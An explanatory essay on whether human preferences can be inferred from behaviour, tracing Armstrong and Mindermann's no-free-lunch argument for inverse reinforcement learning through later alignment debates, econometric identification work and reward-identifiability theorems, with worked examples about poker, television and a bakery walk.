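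*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour relativity over the angels, but the choice doesn't change any prediction. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but a machine that tries to satisfy the person will act differently depending on which account it adopts. One reader suggested that a person who drinks coffee every morning would perhaps rather not, and drinks it only because they can't wake up otherwise. Or perhaps a person who has never touched heroin really wants it, since people who try it go on to behave as if they do, and abstaining is the mistake. With a suitable model of human error, both explanations fit how people behave.

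Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions, because this lets them work out counterfactuals, and that they would still need to do so if they knew every event that will ever happen. This is the best part of his analogy, but it doesn't quite fit. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in counterfactual situations. The equivalent physicist would know what follows from every possible set of initial conditions, and would have no counterfactuals left to work out.

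The contrast between the two fields is not absolute, however. Another reader noted that someone who cared about the welfare of angels might act differently if they believed angels existed. Having several theories that make the same predictions becomes a practical problem when someone acts on a part of a theory that those predictions don't test. People rarely do this in physics, but it is the whole purpose of learning preferences.

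### Would a few obvious rules be enough?

The most common objection is that we often infer what other people want by watching them, and they often agree with our conclusions. Armstrong suggested that people have a mental faculty for estimating one another's wants, and that evolution has made it similar in everyone. Two observers therefore reach similar conclusions about a third person, who reaches similar conclusions by introspection. On this view, the observers succeed because they share assumptions, and the behaviour alone would not be enough. Armstrong expected the faculty to work poorly in unfamiliar situations. It also varies among humans, and he cited a 1984 study in which Americans tended to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances.

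If the shared assumptions are so obvious, perhaps a programmer could write a few of them down. One reader proposed assuming that whatever a person does serves their values better than most of the alternatives. This assumption excludes the reversed greedy pair, under which every action is the worst available, but not the greedy pair, under which every action is the best.

Armstrong expected this to keep happening. He said two bits of information would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but other pairs, almost as degenerate, would satisfy the new rules. A programmer who excluded those too would end up writing out the sensible pair by hand. Kokotajlo replied that if the sensible pair is the simplest, nobody has to worry about slightly more complicated rivals. This disagreement depends on the same unproven premise as before.

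It is also unclear how many assumptions a learner would need. Armstrong argued that separating wants from errors feels simple to people because they have a sense of other minds, but that this sense is very hard to turn into code. He guessed that a learner would need only a few assumptions, though more than some optimists think, but nobody in these exchanges had evidence about the number.

One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper also complained mainly about the lack of evidence, finding strong claims about human irrationality but no human subjects. An experiment could not have changed the theorems, which assume the observer has every possible observation, but it might have shown how much code a good model of human error needs. The same reviewer remarked that researchers already knew that regularisation does not recover the true reward, and that existing methods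 still perform close to the expert and come with some guarantees. That is a fair defence of using these methods to copy an expert driver, but it doesn't help when a machine is supposed to correct the person it learned from. Another reviewer, by contrast, thought the result gave researchers a theoretical reason to model human irrationality.

### Alice at the poker table

Anti-rational planners are hard to take seriously, so Armstrong's *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* presents a more realistic case, devised by Xavier O'Rourke. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold 'em. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has played very confidently and has just raised. Alice can call or fold.

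She may think Bob is very unlikely to hold those two cards, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he does. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and think he will be more receptive later in the evening if he wins.

| What Alice believes | If she wants to win | If she wants to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob probably doesn't have the cards | Call | Fold |
| Bob probably has the cards | Fold | Call |

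If she calls, an observer can exclude two of the four combinations of belief and aim, but both beliefs and both aims remain possible. Asking her may not help, since people have good reason to lie about poker and about whom they fancy. Letting her take more actions, such as raising, would separate the four combinations better, but Armstrong noted that one can then add more beliefs and motives.

Armstrong later conceded part of the objection in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. He granted that we would probably learn what Alice wants by watching how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she tells her closest friends. But he said that we interpret those actions with the same human assumptions. An agent could love Bob and still behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants only money. Armstrong called such an agent perfectly plausible, just not one we would consider human. The concession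 weakens the example somewhat. The example was supposed to show that the problem arises for ordinary people, but more data would probably settle what they want. The ambiguity that remains after all the data again involves an agent that nobody would expect to meet.

### Looking inside

The example was more useful for what Armstrong did with it next. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* he imagined that we could read the program that Alice runs. It combines two estimates of her chance of winning:

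P = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

Here h₁ rates her cards against a random hand, h₂ is based on Bob's manner, and a sets the weight of each. The program calls if P is above 0.55 and otherwise folds.

Suppose h₁ is 0.95 and h₂ is 0.2. With a = 1, P is 0.95 and Alice calls, because she trusts her cards and wants to win. Now suppose the program instead calls when P is below 0.55, and a = 0. P is 0.2 and Alice calls again, but now she trusts her reading of Bob and wants to lose. Anyone who can read the code sees that the same action serves opposite aims. The impossibility theorem concerns what can be learned from a policy, so it doesn't apply to an observer who can also tell apart two programs with the same policy.

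Armstrong soon pointed out that this explanation relies on the names of the variables. The code shows that h₂ depends on how confident Bob looks, but not that h₂ is an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. If she thinks Bob is a bluffer, the same number could mean that she expects to beat him, and then her aim is reversed as well. This is a form of the symbol-grounding problem, the old question in AI and philosophy of what makes a symbol inside a system refer to something outside it.

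Armstrong thought that richer structure would leave fewer plausible interpretations. It would be more reasonable to call h₂ an estimate of Alice's chances if it moved in the right direction each time Bob revealed his cards, or if it also rose when her own cards were better. His harder case comes from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which word on the table it refers to. Bob says "aquatic" and means "dolphin", but Alice's model of his associations leads her to guess "New York", and her model gets worse with every round. She might be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or she might be trying to lose. Armstrong would say that she is trying to win if the faulty part belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him. He suggested that, for people, brain scans might provide some of the evidence that the code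 provides here.

Armstrong defined a proto-preference as a person's mental model of a situation together with a label that marks some outcome in it as better or worse. A reader of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that when Alice imagines Bob's point of view, her brain also contains a model of Bob with his own labels, which are not her preferences. Someone has to decide which labels count as hers, and whether her reflexes express values. The reader predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not make these distinctions now or in ten years. Armstrong admitted that neuroscience of this kind was mostly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum. The reader still considered Armstrong's approach to value learning the most promising one.

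### What a normative assumption is

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguished three kinds of knowledge of an agent. Black-box knowledge is knowledge of its policy. White-box knowledge also covers its internal algorithm. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels identifying which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Simplicity is a good guide for choosing among the many algorithms that produce the same policy, but a bad one for choosing labels, because the simplest labelling may call nearly the whole system the "action selector" and leave "beliefs" and "preferences" as parts that only pass information along. That labelling is almost exactly the indifferent planner.

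A normative assumption is a premise about what an agent values, or about which of its actions are errors. It justifies one labelling over another, and it does not follow from the agent's behaviour or its unlabelled algorithm. Armstrong's examples include the general assumption that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and the more specific one that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Other normative assumptions are the judgement that a coffee drinker may be dependent while someone who avoids heroin is not making a mistake, and the premise that the numbers in Alice's program mean what their names suggest.

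Programmers often make such assumptions without noticing. In Armstrong's example, a team building a clickbait detector collects examples and adjusts the system until its classifications look right. But clickbait is what people click on and would not really have wanted to read, so the programmers are relying on their own view of what readers want. Armstrong didn't object to this, since programmers and readers mostly agree, but he expected such systems to work badly in unfamiliar situations and for people whose judgements differ from the programmers'.

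In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong restated the paper's argument about information as the claim that normative assumptions have to supply whatever the policy leaves out. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives the example of a chocolate auction in which the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. The bidder prefers either milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour". If we know that the bidder is unbiased, the higher bid shows which they prefer. But if the descriptions can distort bids, we have to specify how before we can infer the preference from the bids.

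Some critics say the necessary assumptions are obviously true, so there is no problem. Armstrong thinks this is hardly a disagreement. He sees himself as choosing to accept the assumptions because they match our intuitions, while his critics think our intuitions match the assumptions because they are true, but in both cases someone has to build them into the machine.

### Armstrong's plan for assembling a utility function

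In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for doing this, which he also discussed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Under this agenda, the machine would do most of the inference, as in IRL, but people would decide in advance what counts as a preference.

His basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison that a person makes in their own mind between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. He acknowledges that locating preferences in mental models is itself a normative assumption. Since nobody has all their partial preferences in mind at once, the machine would also estimate how the person would answer short hypothetical questions that don't put them in an unusual frame of mind. Each partial preference has a weight for how strongly the person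 holds it, with less weight for extreme situations that the person can't imagine well. The machine would group similar preferences, extend them to situations the person has never considered, put them on a common scale and add them up. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, would raise or lower the weights.

For the television watcher, the procedure might find a wish for another episode with a weight of 3 and a wish to be rested with a weight of 2, which favours television. If the person also wishes they were someone who went to bed on time, that might raise the second weight to 4 and reverse the result. The choice between the rational pair and the present-biased one would then depend on the person's own opinion of their late nights. But the result also depends on how much a meta-preference may change a weight, which behaviour doesn't determine. Armstrong acknowledged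 many such free choices and hoped they would not matter much, provided the outcome avoided disaster. He gave the plan a little over a 10% chance of being a workable route to safe AI, and a 95% chance of containing ideas that would help other approaches.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, liked the outline more than most proposals but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* he recalled that image recognition had advanced when researchers stopped designing features by hand and used larger models. He suspected that most of the difficulty was hidden in extracting partial preferences, since the machine would need to understand the mental model behind each comparison. He also distrusted the role of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them.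 He did not propose simply training a model to predict people instead, because human values appear only in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and a machine rewarded for accuracy alone will move towards the more detailed descriptions.

### Without a true answer to find

All of these proposals treat preferences as something to estimate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes defining human values as preferences or a utility function as the dominant approach in the theory and practice of AI alignment. Some researchers have concluded that there may be no correct answer to estimate. Armstrong said in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, that there is no "true essence of human value" for a machine to reach. This did not make him pessimistic, since without a fixed target there is no proof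 that alignment must fail, just as there is none that it must succeed. He had turned to studying how people extend a concept to new circumstances, as when the claim that all men are created equal eventually led to votes for women. He believed that solving this problem would also partly solve the symbol-grounding problem, but said that he had not proved it.

Steiner's *New year, new research agenda post* also starts from the view that people have no hidden essence of value. If they are physical systems without one, someone has to choose how to model them, and he wants people's own views to guide the choice. A machine would generate a huge number of predictive models of the world, each with a claim about what a person values, and score them by initial rules. It would then look for what the person thinks about being modelled and revise the rules accordingly. A smoker is easy to predict as someone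 who wants cigarettes, but may want others to regard the craving as an addiction. The revised rules would give that view more weight, and the process would run again. Steiner listed the steps he didn't know how to carry out, which he called miracles. One is deciding which revealed preferences to treat as biases at the start. So normative assumptions remain in his scheme, although the person can partly revise them.

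Saarinen reviewed more radical proposals in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024). One, by the philosophers Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, starts from the difficulty of comparing how much two people enjoy something. If two people want the last cookie, and each reports their enjoyment on a private scale, no fact determines who would enjoy it more. The two people settle the matter by a convention that could have been different. Narens and Skyrms model how such a convention forms. In their model, each person judges how the gap between their own best and worst outcomes compares with the other's, and the model predicts which convention the two will settle on. Saarinen suggested that a machine could learn to follow the convention instead of looking for a correct value.

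This method doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, though it may be a good way to divide a cookie. The model begins with two people who already have utility functions and know their own best and worst outcomes. An observer who sees only their behaviour would first have to work out their utility functions and their best and worst outcomes.

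## How the argument reached machine-learning research

Armstrong and his critics argued mostly in essays and comments for other alignment researchers, while the theorems on what behaviour reveals appeared in machine-learning papers. The documents only partly support tracing these papers to the 2018 argument, though some of them share its description of a person as a function from rewards to policies. One line of influence runs from Armstrong and Mindermann through Rohin Shah to researchers at Berkeley and Oxford. Most of the mathematics comes from older work in control theory and economics.

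### Shah's list of ways round the result

Shah began *Value Learning*, a series on the Alignment Forum about whether giving an AI the correct utility function could avert catastrophe, in 2018. He was then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where he worked with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. The series began with his essay on ambitious value learning, followed by Christiano's on the easy goal inference problem and Armstrong's on the machine with the X button.

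Shah brought the argument together in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, posted in November 2018. Christiano had said that a machine must model people's mistakes to outperform them. Shah added that if safe systems don't outperform people, economic incentives will lead someone to use an unsafe technique that does. Behaviour alone does not supply a model of those mistakes. A programmer could write one down, but people are so complicated that any such model will be wrong. This mismatch between the model and how people actually choose, called misspecification, causes its own problems. Shah thought researchers might still find a utility function that was good enough to optimise, even if it was not the true one. He listed the approaches they were trying but declined to say how feasible each was.

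Some researchers assume an error model and hope that it isn't too far wrong. Owain Evans and colleagues specified the model exactly, for instance by assuming that the person is a hyperbolic discounter, whose impatience is strongest for rewards that are near. Shah's paper on unknown biases describes a method that assumes less and learns the error model together with the reward. He noted that the method still had to assume something, or it would probably have inferred the negative of the true utility function.

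Others look inside the planner, as Armstrong did with Alice's program. A reader wanted to work out the psychology of human values before trying to turn them into a utility function. The reader compared values to the law, which people update when a case arises that the old categories did not cover. Knowing how people revise their values in such cases might show us how a machine should revise its own.

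Researchers could also build in assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences. Shah's examples were that regret is bad and that lying about values is similar to lying about facts. If the television watcher regrets the late night every morning, the assumption about regret counts against the rational pair and against the pair in which they hate a good night's sleep even more than television, although both pairs fit the evening behaviour perfectly. Researchers could also have a machine assume that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they don't. Shah knew of no work on resolving such conflicts but was optimistic about the idea.

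The last route is to accept a slightly wrong utility function and optimise it less hard. Shah's main example was the quantilizer, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. Suppose a helper has 100 ordinary plans for the television watcher's evening, and an error in its utility function puts a terrible plan first. A maximiser would always choose that plan, while a quantilizer picking from the top ten would choose it one time in ten. This helps if the function is wrong about a few plans, but if it has the wrong sign, the top ten plans are the ten worst, so a quantilizer offers little protection against the reversed pairs.

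Shah did not consider uncertainty about the utility function a solution, although CHAI had worked on it a good deal. Once a machine has learned everything it can, it maximises the average of the remaining candidate functions, so it is again optimising a single function, with all the same problems.

Shah was also puzzled that people distinguish rational from anti-rational behaviour so easily. A reader asked him to imagine two people running businesses, one optimising for profit and the other "anti-optimising for negative profit". The reader would not expect to be able to tell them apart, and doubted that they differed in any relevant way. Shah answered that he would not believe the second description, because he has a strong prior that people pursue what they want.

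Rohin Shah suggested a source for this prior a month later, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). He thought an observer uses their own way of thinking as a stand-in for the other person's planner. Shah is not much of a dancer, but if he sees someone doing a lot of hip-hop, he infers that they like it, because he does things he likes. This requires the observer and the dancer to think alike, but not to want the same things. He expected people to be worse at inferring the preferences of someone who thinks differently, such as someone from another culture.

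Shah had become less optimistic about IRL by then, only partly because of human biases. He thought that even a successful algorithm would produce a utility function that nobody should optimise into the far future. If people could one day copy themselves as software, one person could make millions of copies and decide every vote, and a machine that had learned today's egalitarian values might allow it. Later parts of the series re-examined the arguments for using utility functions at all. The impossibility result was one of several reasons Shah had to look for a different approach.

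### Who cites the 2018 paper, and for what

Shah's academic paper and Armstrong and Mindermann's refer to each other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Shah's as an anonymous draft, then under review for a 2019 conference, and call it "a promising first try". They also thank Shah, Russell and Adam Gleave, another machine-learning researcher. The published version of Shah's paper, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), warns that the most natural algorithm, which trains planner and reward together, "falls prey to the impossibility result" because it cannot exclude the reversed pairs.

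The 2018 argument did shape one piece of machine-learning research, Shah's work on human biases. In the podcast he described this work as applying "the hammer of deep learning" to those biases. Others already knew of a result showing that this cannot work in general, so he asked which assumptions, weaker than the usual ones, would still allow some reasonable form of IRL.

The argument is connected to the identifiability theorems more through the people involved than through content. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using various kinds of data. Russell and Gleave are among the co-authors, and Joar Skalse had an affiliation with the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked. But in reviewing earlier research, they cite the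 2018 paper, together with Shah's, only for the idea that an IRL algorithm inverts a model of the expert's planning. For earlier results on ambiguity, they cite Ng and Russell, Cao and colleagues, and others. They did address an open problem from AI safety, how to choose and evaluate sources of data on rewards, but they took it from a different 2018 paper, by Jan Leike and colleagues.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites Armstrong and Mindermann more oddly, placing them, again beside Shah, among researchers who try to learn the behavioural model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mainly claimed that data alone cannot supply such a model, though they hoped that a few assumptions would let an algorithm learn the rest.

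In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a behavioural model is a function from reward functions to policies, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. The observer sees the policy f(R\*), where R\* is the true reward function and f is the behavioural model. When f is fixed, the observer cannot distinguish R\* from any other reward function that f maps to the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also let f vary, so the observer cannot rule out any reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate treat a wrong f as a second difficulty, separate from the ambiguity that remains when f is right. They consider the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour "practically impossible to fully capture with a simple model",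 which is close to Christiano's view.

Other papers on identifiability draw on different sources. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites Amin and Singh's paper, which is older than the 2018 argument, and a preprint by Skalse and colleagues. Cao and colleagues begin their history of the problem with the control theorist Rudolf Kalman in 1964 and continue with the economists of the 1970s, but they do not include the 2018 argument.

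### The economists' version of the problem

Kalman asked whether an observer of an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost function it minimises. In the 1970s economists took up similar questions, such as what one can learn from changes in labour demand over time. They wanted the true reward function so that they could forecast the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model that only summarises past behaviour will fail at such forecasts.

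*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, researchers could not tell from past data what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car buyers want and simulated their choices under other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

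John Rust, the second author of this review, helped found the field of dynamic discrete choice in the 1980s. According to the review, Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) all showed that choices alone do not determine payoffs, even if the chooser is rational. In the formula for noisy choice with β = 1, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice frequencies equals the difference between the values of the two options. Ana chose the bakery on 73 evenings in 100, which gives ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, the difference between her values of 11 and 10. Observing more evenings would make the estimate of this difference more precise but would never reveal the values themselves. In general, with n states and k actions in each, an observer can learn n(k − 1) independent numbers from behaviour, but the reward function has nk unknowns, one more for each state.

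Economists often make up the shortage by normalisation. They assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor, and can then work out all the other rewards from the choice frequencies. For example, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that giving up on a serialised story is worth 0 to its readers.

Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". Suppose an economist assumes that every step that brings Ana home or keeps her there is worth 0, when it is really worth 1. The model still reproduces her 73% exactly if it also values a visit to the bakery at 1 instead of the true 2. Roadworks then add an empty stretch of street, worth 0, on the way to the bakery. The economist now values the bakery route at 0.9 and the walk home at 0, and predicts that Ana will go by the bakery on 71% of evenings. The true values are 9.9 and 10, so she goes on slightly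 fewer than half. The prediction is wrong because the economist treated her home as no better than an empty street, and the original record could not have revealed that mistake.

Rawat and Rust also describe a trivial estimator that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. It fits any behaviour perfectly, but it implies that people get the most reward from whatever they do most often and that the future makes no difference to them. It therefore closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair.

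However, the economists' ambiguity differs from the one in the 2018 argument. An economist who watched Ana after the roadworks would see that the 71% prediction was wrong and could correct the anchor. No such experiment would distinguish Ana from her anti-rational counterpart. The economists avoid this problem by assuming that people maximise.

### Reporting a range

Normalisation adds assumptions until only one answer is left. The econometrician Charles Manski developed an alternative called partial identification. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people a yes-or-no question and 80 answer, 48 of them saying yes. If the pollster assumes that the other 20 would answer in the same proportions, the estimate is 60% yes. Without this assumption, it could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. In Manski's approach, the analyst reports the range and shows how much each further assumption would narrow it.

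Skalse and colleagues follow Manski explicitly. They say that researchers on reward learning have commonly responded to ambiguity by adding constraints until only one reward function fits the data. They instead describe all the reward functions that fit under given assumptions, so that practitioners can check whether the differences among them matter for their purposes. Economists have obtained similar results. According to Rawat and Rust, Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showed that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data, while others depend on the normalisation.

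In these terms, Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem shows that the range includes every reward function if the analyst assumes nothing about the planner. Whether a few modest assumptions would be enough, as they hoped, then depends on how much each one narrows the range.

Yet Armstrong and Mindermann did not draw on this tradition, and they cite none of the econometricians' papers on identification. From economics, they cite Paul Samuelson's 1948 paper on revealed preference (the idea that choices show what people want) and work by Kahneman and Tversky on how people depart from rationality.

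In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) suggests a reason the fields stayed apart: economics is an inference culture, which tries to understand the world, while reinforcement learning is a control culture, which tries to act in it. Econometricians mostly have to use data they did not generate, so their defining problem is whether the data can distinguish one model from another. Reinforcement learning researchers usually have a simulator that produces as much data as they like, and worry more about whether an algorithm will finish in time. Researchers still repeat one another's work. Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 paper that derived the formula for noisy choice from random shocks to people's preferences, apparently unaware that economists had done so decades earlier.

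### What would exist without the 2018 argument

Nearly all the theorems about known planners would probably exist without the no-free-lunch argument. Ng and Russell had described the ambiguity in 2000, economists had analysed it for noisy choosers by 2002, and Amin and Singh had asked which experiments would reduce it by 2016. Skalse and colleagues took their open problem from Leike and their approach to ambiguity from Manski. Several of these people knew one another and may have discussed the argument, so it may have had more influence than the citations show. Shah would probably still have tried to learn human biases, but he might have taken longer to see which assumptions he needed.

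The unknown planner gets much less attention in the older literature. Rawat and Rust reached this question independently in 2026, without citing Armstrong and Mindermann. They write that people are evidently not perfect optimisers, since the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess. They report "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on finding out whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

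One of the studies they cite handles the problem by fixing the reward in advance. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) assumed that a professional tennis player who is serving wants to win the game. This let them infer players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves, and they argued that distorted beliefs explain why players serve less well than they could. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption, but it is normative in Armstrong's sense, like assuming that Alice wants to win at poker.

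## What behaviour reveals when the planner is known

Economists who assume that people maximise settle Armstrong and Mindermann's question by assumption, which leaves a narrower one. If an observer knows exactly how a person turns rewards into choices, how much do the choices reveal about the rewards? Ng and Russell answered this for perfect choosers, and Cao and colleagues for noisy ones, each for a restricted kind of reward function. Skalse and colleagues developed a single framework that covers several planners and also data other than behaviour, such as a person's judgement that one evening went better than another.

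### Sorting reward functions into groups

We can treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what an observer with unlimited data would see. A planner is a data source whose output is a policy. The invariance partition of f groups together reward functions for which f returns the same output. No amount of data from that source can distinguish reward functions in the same group.

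On any one evening, the television watcher chooses between television, worth t, and sleep, worth 0.9b. If they always choose the better option, and sometimes one and sometimes the other when the two are equal, their choices sort the possible reward functions into only three groups: those with t above 0.9b, those with t below it, and those with the two equal. If they instead choose Boltzmann-rationally with β = 1, and watch television on 53% of evenings, the observer can work out that t − 0.9b = ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. Each value of this difference has its own group, but the observer still can't distinguish reward functions within a group, such as t = 0.3, b = 0.2 and t = 0.75, b = 0.7.

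Each of these narrow groups lies inside one of the three broad ones. In general, a data source f is no more ambiguous than g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), so the partition of f refines the partition of g. Here the noisy chooser's behaviour reveals strictly more about the reward than the perfect chooser's.

The same definition applies to the uses of a reward function. Let g(R) be the result that a helper wants to calculate from R, such as the best policy. Reward functions in the same group of g give the same result. If each group of the data source f lies inside a group of g, the helper gets the right result from any reward function that fits the data. Skalse and colleagues would say that this use tolerates the ambiguity of f.

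A helper who only has to choose between television and bed needs to know the sign of t − 0.9b. That sign is the same for every reward function in a noisy group, so the ambiguity does no harm. But suppose the helper could also arrange an evening walk worth 0.5. The walk is the best option if t = 0.3 and b = 0.2, while television is best if t = 0.75 and b = 0.7. Those two reward functions are in the same group, so the helper cannot tell which option is best, and observing more evenings of the same kind would not help.

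If we can calculate g's output from f's output, g is at least as ambiguous as f. Every policy considered here depends on the reward function only through long-run values, so reward functions that give the same values also give the same policy.

### What an optimal policy leaves open

Ana's evenings involve four rewards. Call them k for going to the bakery, c for coming home from it, w for walking straight home, and h for each later step at home. In the original example k is 2 and the other three are 1. With a discount rate of 0.9, the bakery route is worth k + 0.9c + 8.1h and the straight walk is worth w + 9h, so the bakery route is ahead by

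D = k + 0.9c − w − 0.9h,

which comes to 2 + 0.9 − 1 − 0.9 = 1. If Ana chooses perfectly and goes by the bakery every evening, the observer learns that D is above zero and nothing else about the four numbers.

Skalse and colleagues proved the general version. Start from a reward function R₁ and pick any function Ψ that gives a number to each state. Then choose new rewards R₂ so that, for every state s and action a,

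E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here S′ is the state that the action leads to, and E averages over the possibilities. Ψ becomes the long-run value under the new rewards. Every action that was optimal before attains it, and every other action falls short by as much or as little as one likes. They call such a change an optimality-preserving transformation, and an optimal policy determines the reward function up to these changes and no others. For Ana, setting Ψ to zero everywhere gives k = c = h = 0, as potential shaping did earlier, but w can now be any negative number, −1,000 as well as −1.

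The theorem assumes that a perfect chooser takes each optimal action some of the time, so any action they never take must be worse. Without this assumption, the all-zero reward function again fits any behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that if the chooser uses any other rule to pick among equally good actions, the observer may not even be able to work out the full set of optimal policies.

The theorem also assumes that a person's choice among equally good actions reveals nothing more about their reward function. In principle, someone could take one of two equally good actions with a probability whose decimal digits encode their entire reward function, and their policy would then reveal it completely. Nobody behaves like this, but the example shows that how much behaviour reveals depends on the exact form of the planner.

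Even a helper who wants only to act well may need to know more than the optimal policy. Practical learning algorithms often find a policy that is good but not optimal, so it matters how the reward function ranks the other policies. Skalse and Abate proved that the optimal policies do not in general determine this ranking, except where there is only one state and two actions. Suppose Ana could also walk home past a building site, and that this route is worth 4 to her, the straight walk 10 and the bakery route 11. A learned reward function that swaps the 4 and the 10 has the same optimal policy. A machine that used it and overlooked the bakery would send her past the building site, for a regret of 7, compared with 1 for the straight walk.

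### Noisy choice and potential shaping

IRL researchers commonly use two noisy planners. Both make the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), but each defines Q differently. Skalse and colleagues define a Boltzmann-rational person as one who values each action as if they would choose perfectly from then on. Under the maximal causal entropy (MCE) model, the person expects to go on choosing noisily and earns a bonus for keeping their choices random. Skalse and Abate suggest that this might describe real people, since a traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections they could miss. Ana makes only one real choice each evening, so the two models give the same probabilities for her.

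A short calculation extends Ng, Harada and Russell's result on potential shaping to the MCE model. The long-run values in that model are the only solution of

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)], where V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, b)).

The sum runs over all actions b, and V is a softened version of the maximum. Now add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and guess that the new long-run values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting the same number from every Q in a state lowers V by that number, so the new V is V(s) − Φ(s). Putting this into the right-hand side of the equation gives

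E[R(s, a, S′) + γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) + γV(S′) − γΦ(S′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The two γΦ(S′) terms cancel, so the guess solves the equation. In the choice probabilities, the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it also cancels and the policy stays the same.

The calculation also works in reverse. If two reward functions lead to the same MCE policy, the ratios between choice probabilities agree, so in each state the two sets of Q-values differ by a number Φ(s) that doesn't depend on the action. By the same equation, the expected rewards then differ by exactly the shaping term. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), with Cao and colleagues supplying the version for machine learning. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, the policy leaves only one number per state undetermined, which explains the shortfall the economists had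 counted.

Ana's three states are enough to see what this means. Keep the potential at the office and at home at zero, and give the bakery a potential of −3 or of 10:

| | Original | Bakery potential −3 | Bakery potential 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Going to the bakery (k) | 2 | −0.7 | 11 |
| Coming home from the bakery (c) | 1 | 4 | −9 |
| Walking straight home (w) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each later step at home (h) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
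| Value of the bakery route | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Value of the straight walk | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Evenings by the bakery, if β = 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

In the second column Ana dislikes the queue but enjoys bringing bread home, and in the third she loves arriving at the bakery and hates leaving. No record of her evenings could favor one of the three accounts over the others. The 73% determines one number, D = 1, which leaves three degrees of freedom among the four unknown rewards. We can choose the potentials of three states freely, so potential shaping explains all of the ambiguity in this small world.

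### Rewards that depend on luck

Unpredictable outcomes add a further ambiguity. Suppose the bakery is shut on one evening in five, and Ana then ends up at home. Heading for the bakery now gives her x if it is open and y if it is shut, with true values x = 2 and y = 1. The expected reward is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, which makes the route worth 10.8, and with β = 1 she takes it on about 69% of evenings. But she chooses before she knows whether the bakery is open, so only the weighted average of x and y affects her choice. The pair x = 0, y = 9 has the same average and so predicts the same behaviour, although it implies that Ana would rather find the bakery shut.

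Skalse and colleagues named this kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward among the possible results of an action without changing the expected reward of any action in any state. It can also assign any reward to a transition that cannot happen, such as getting from the office to the bakery by walking straight home.

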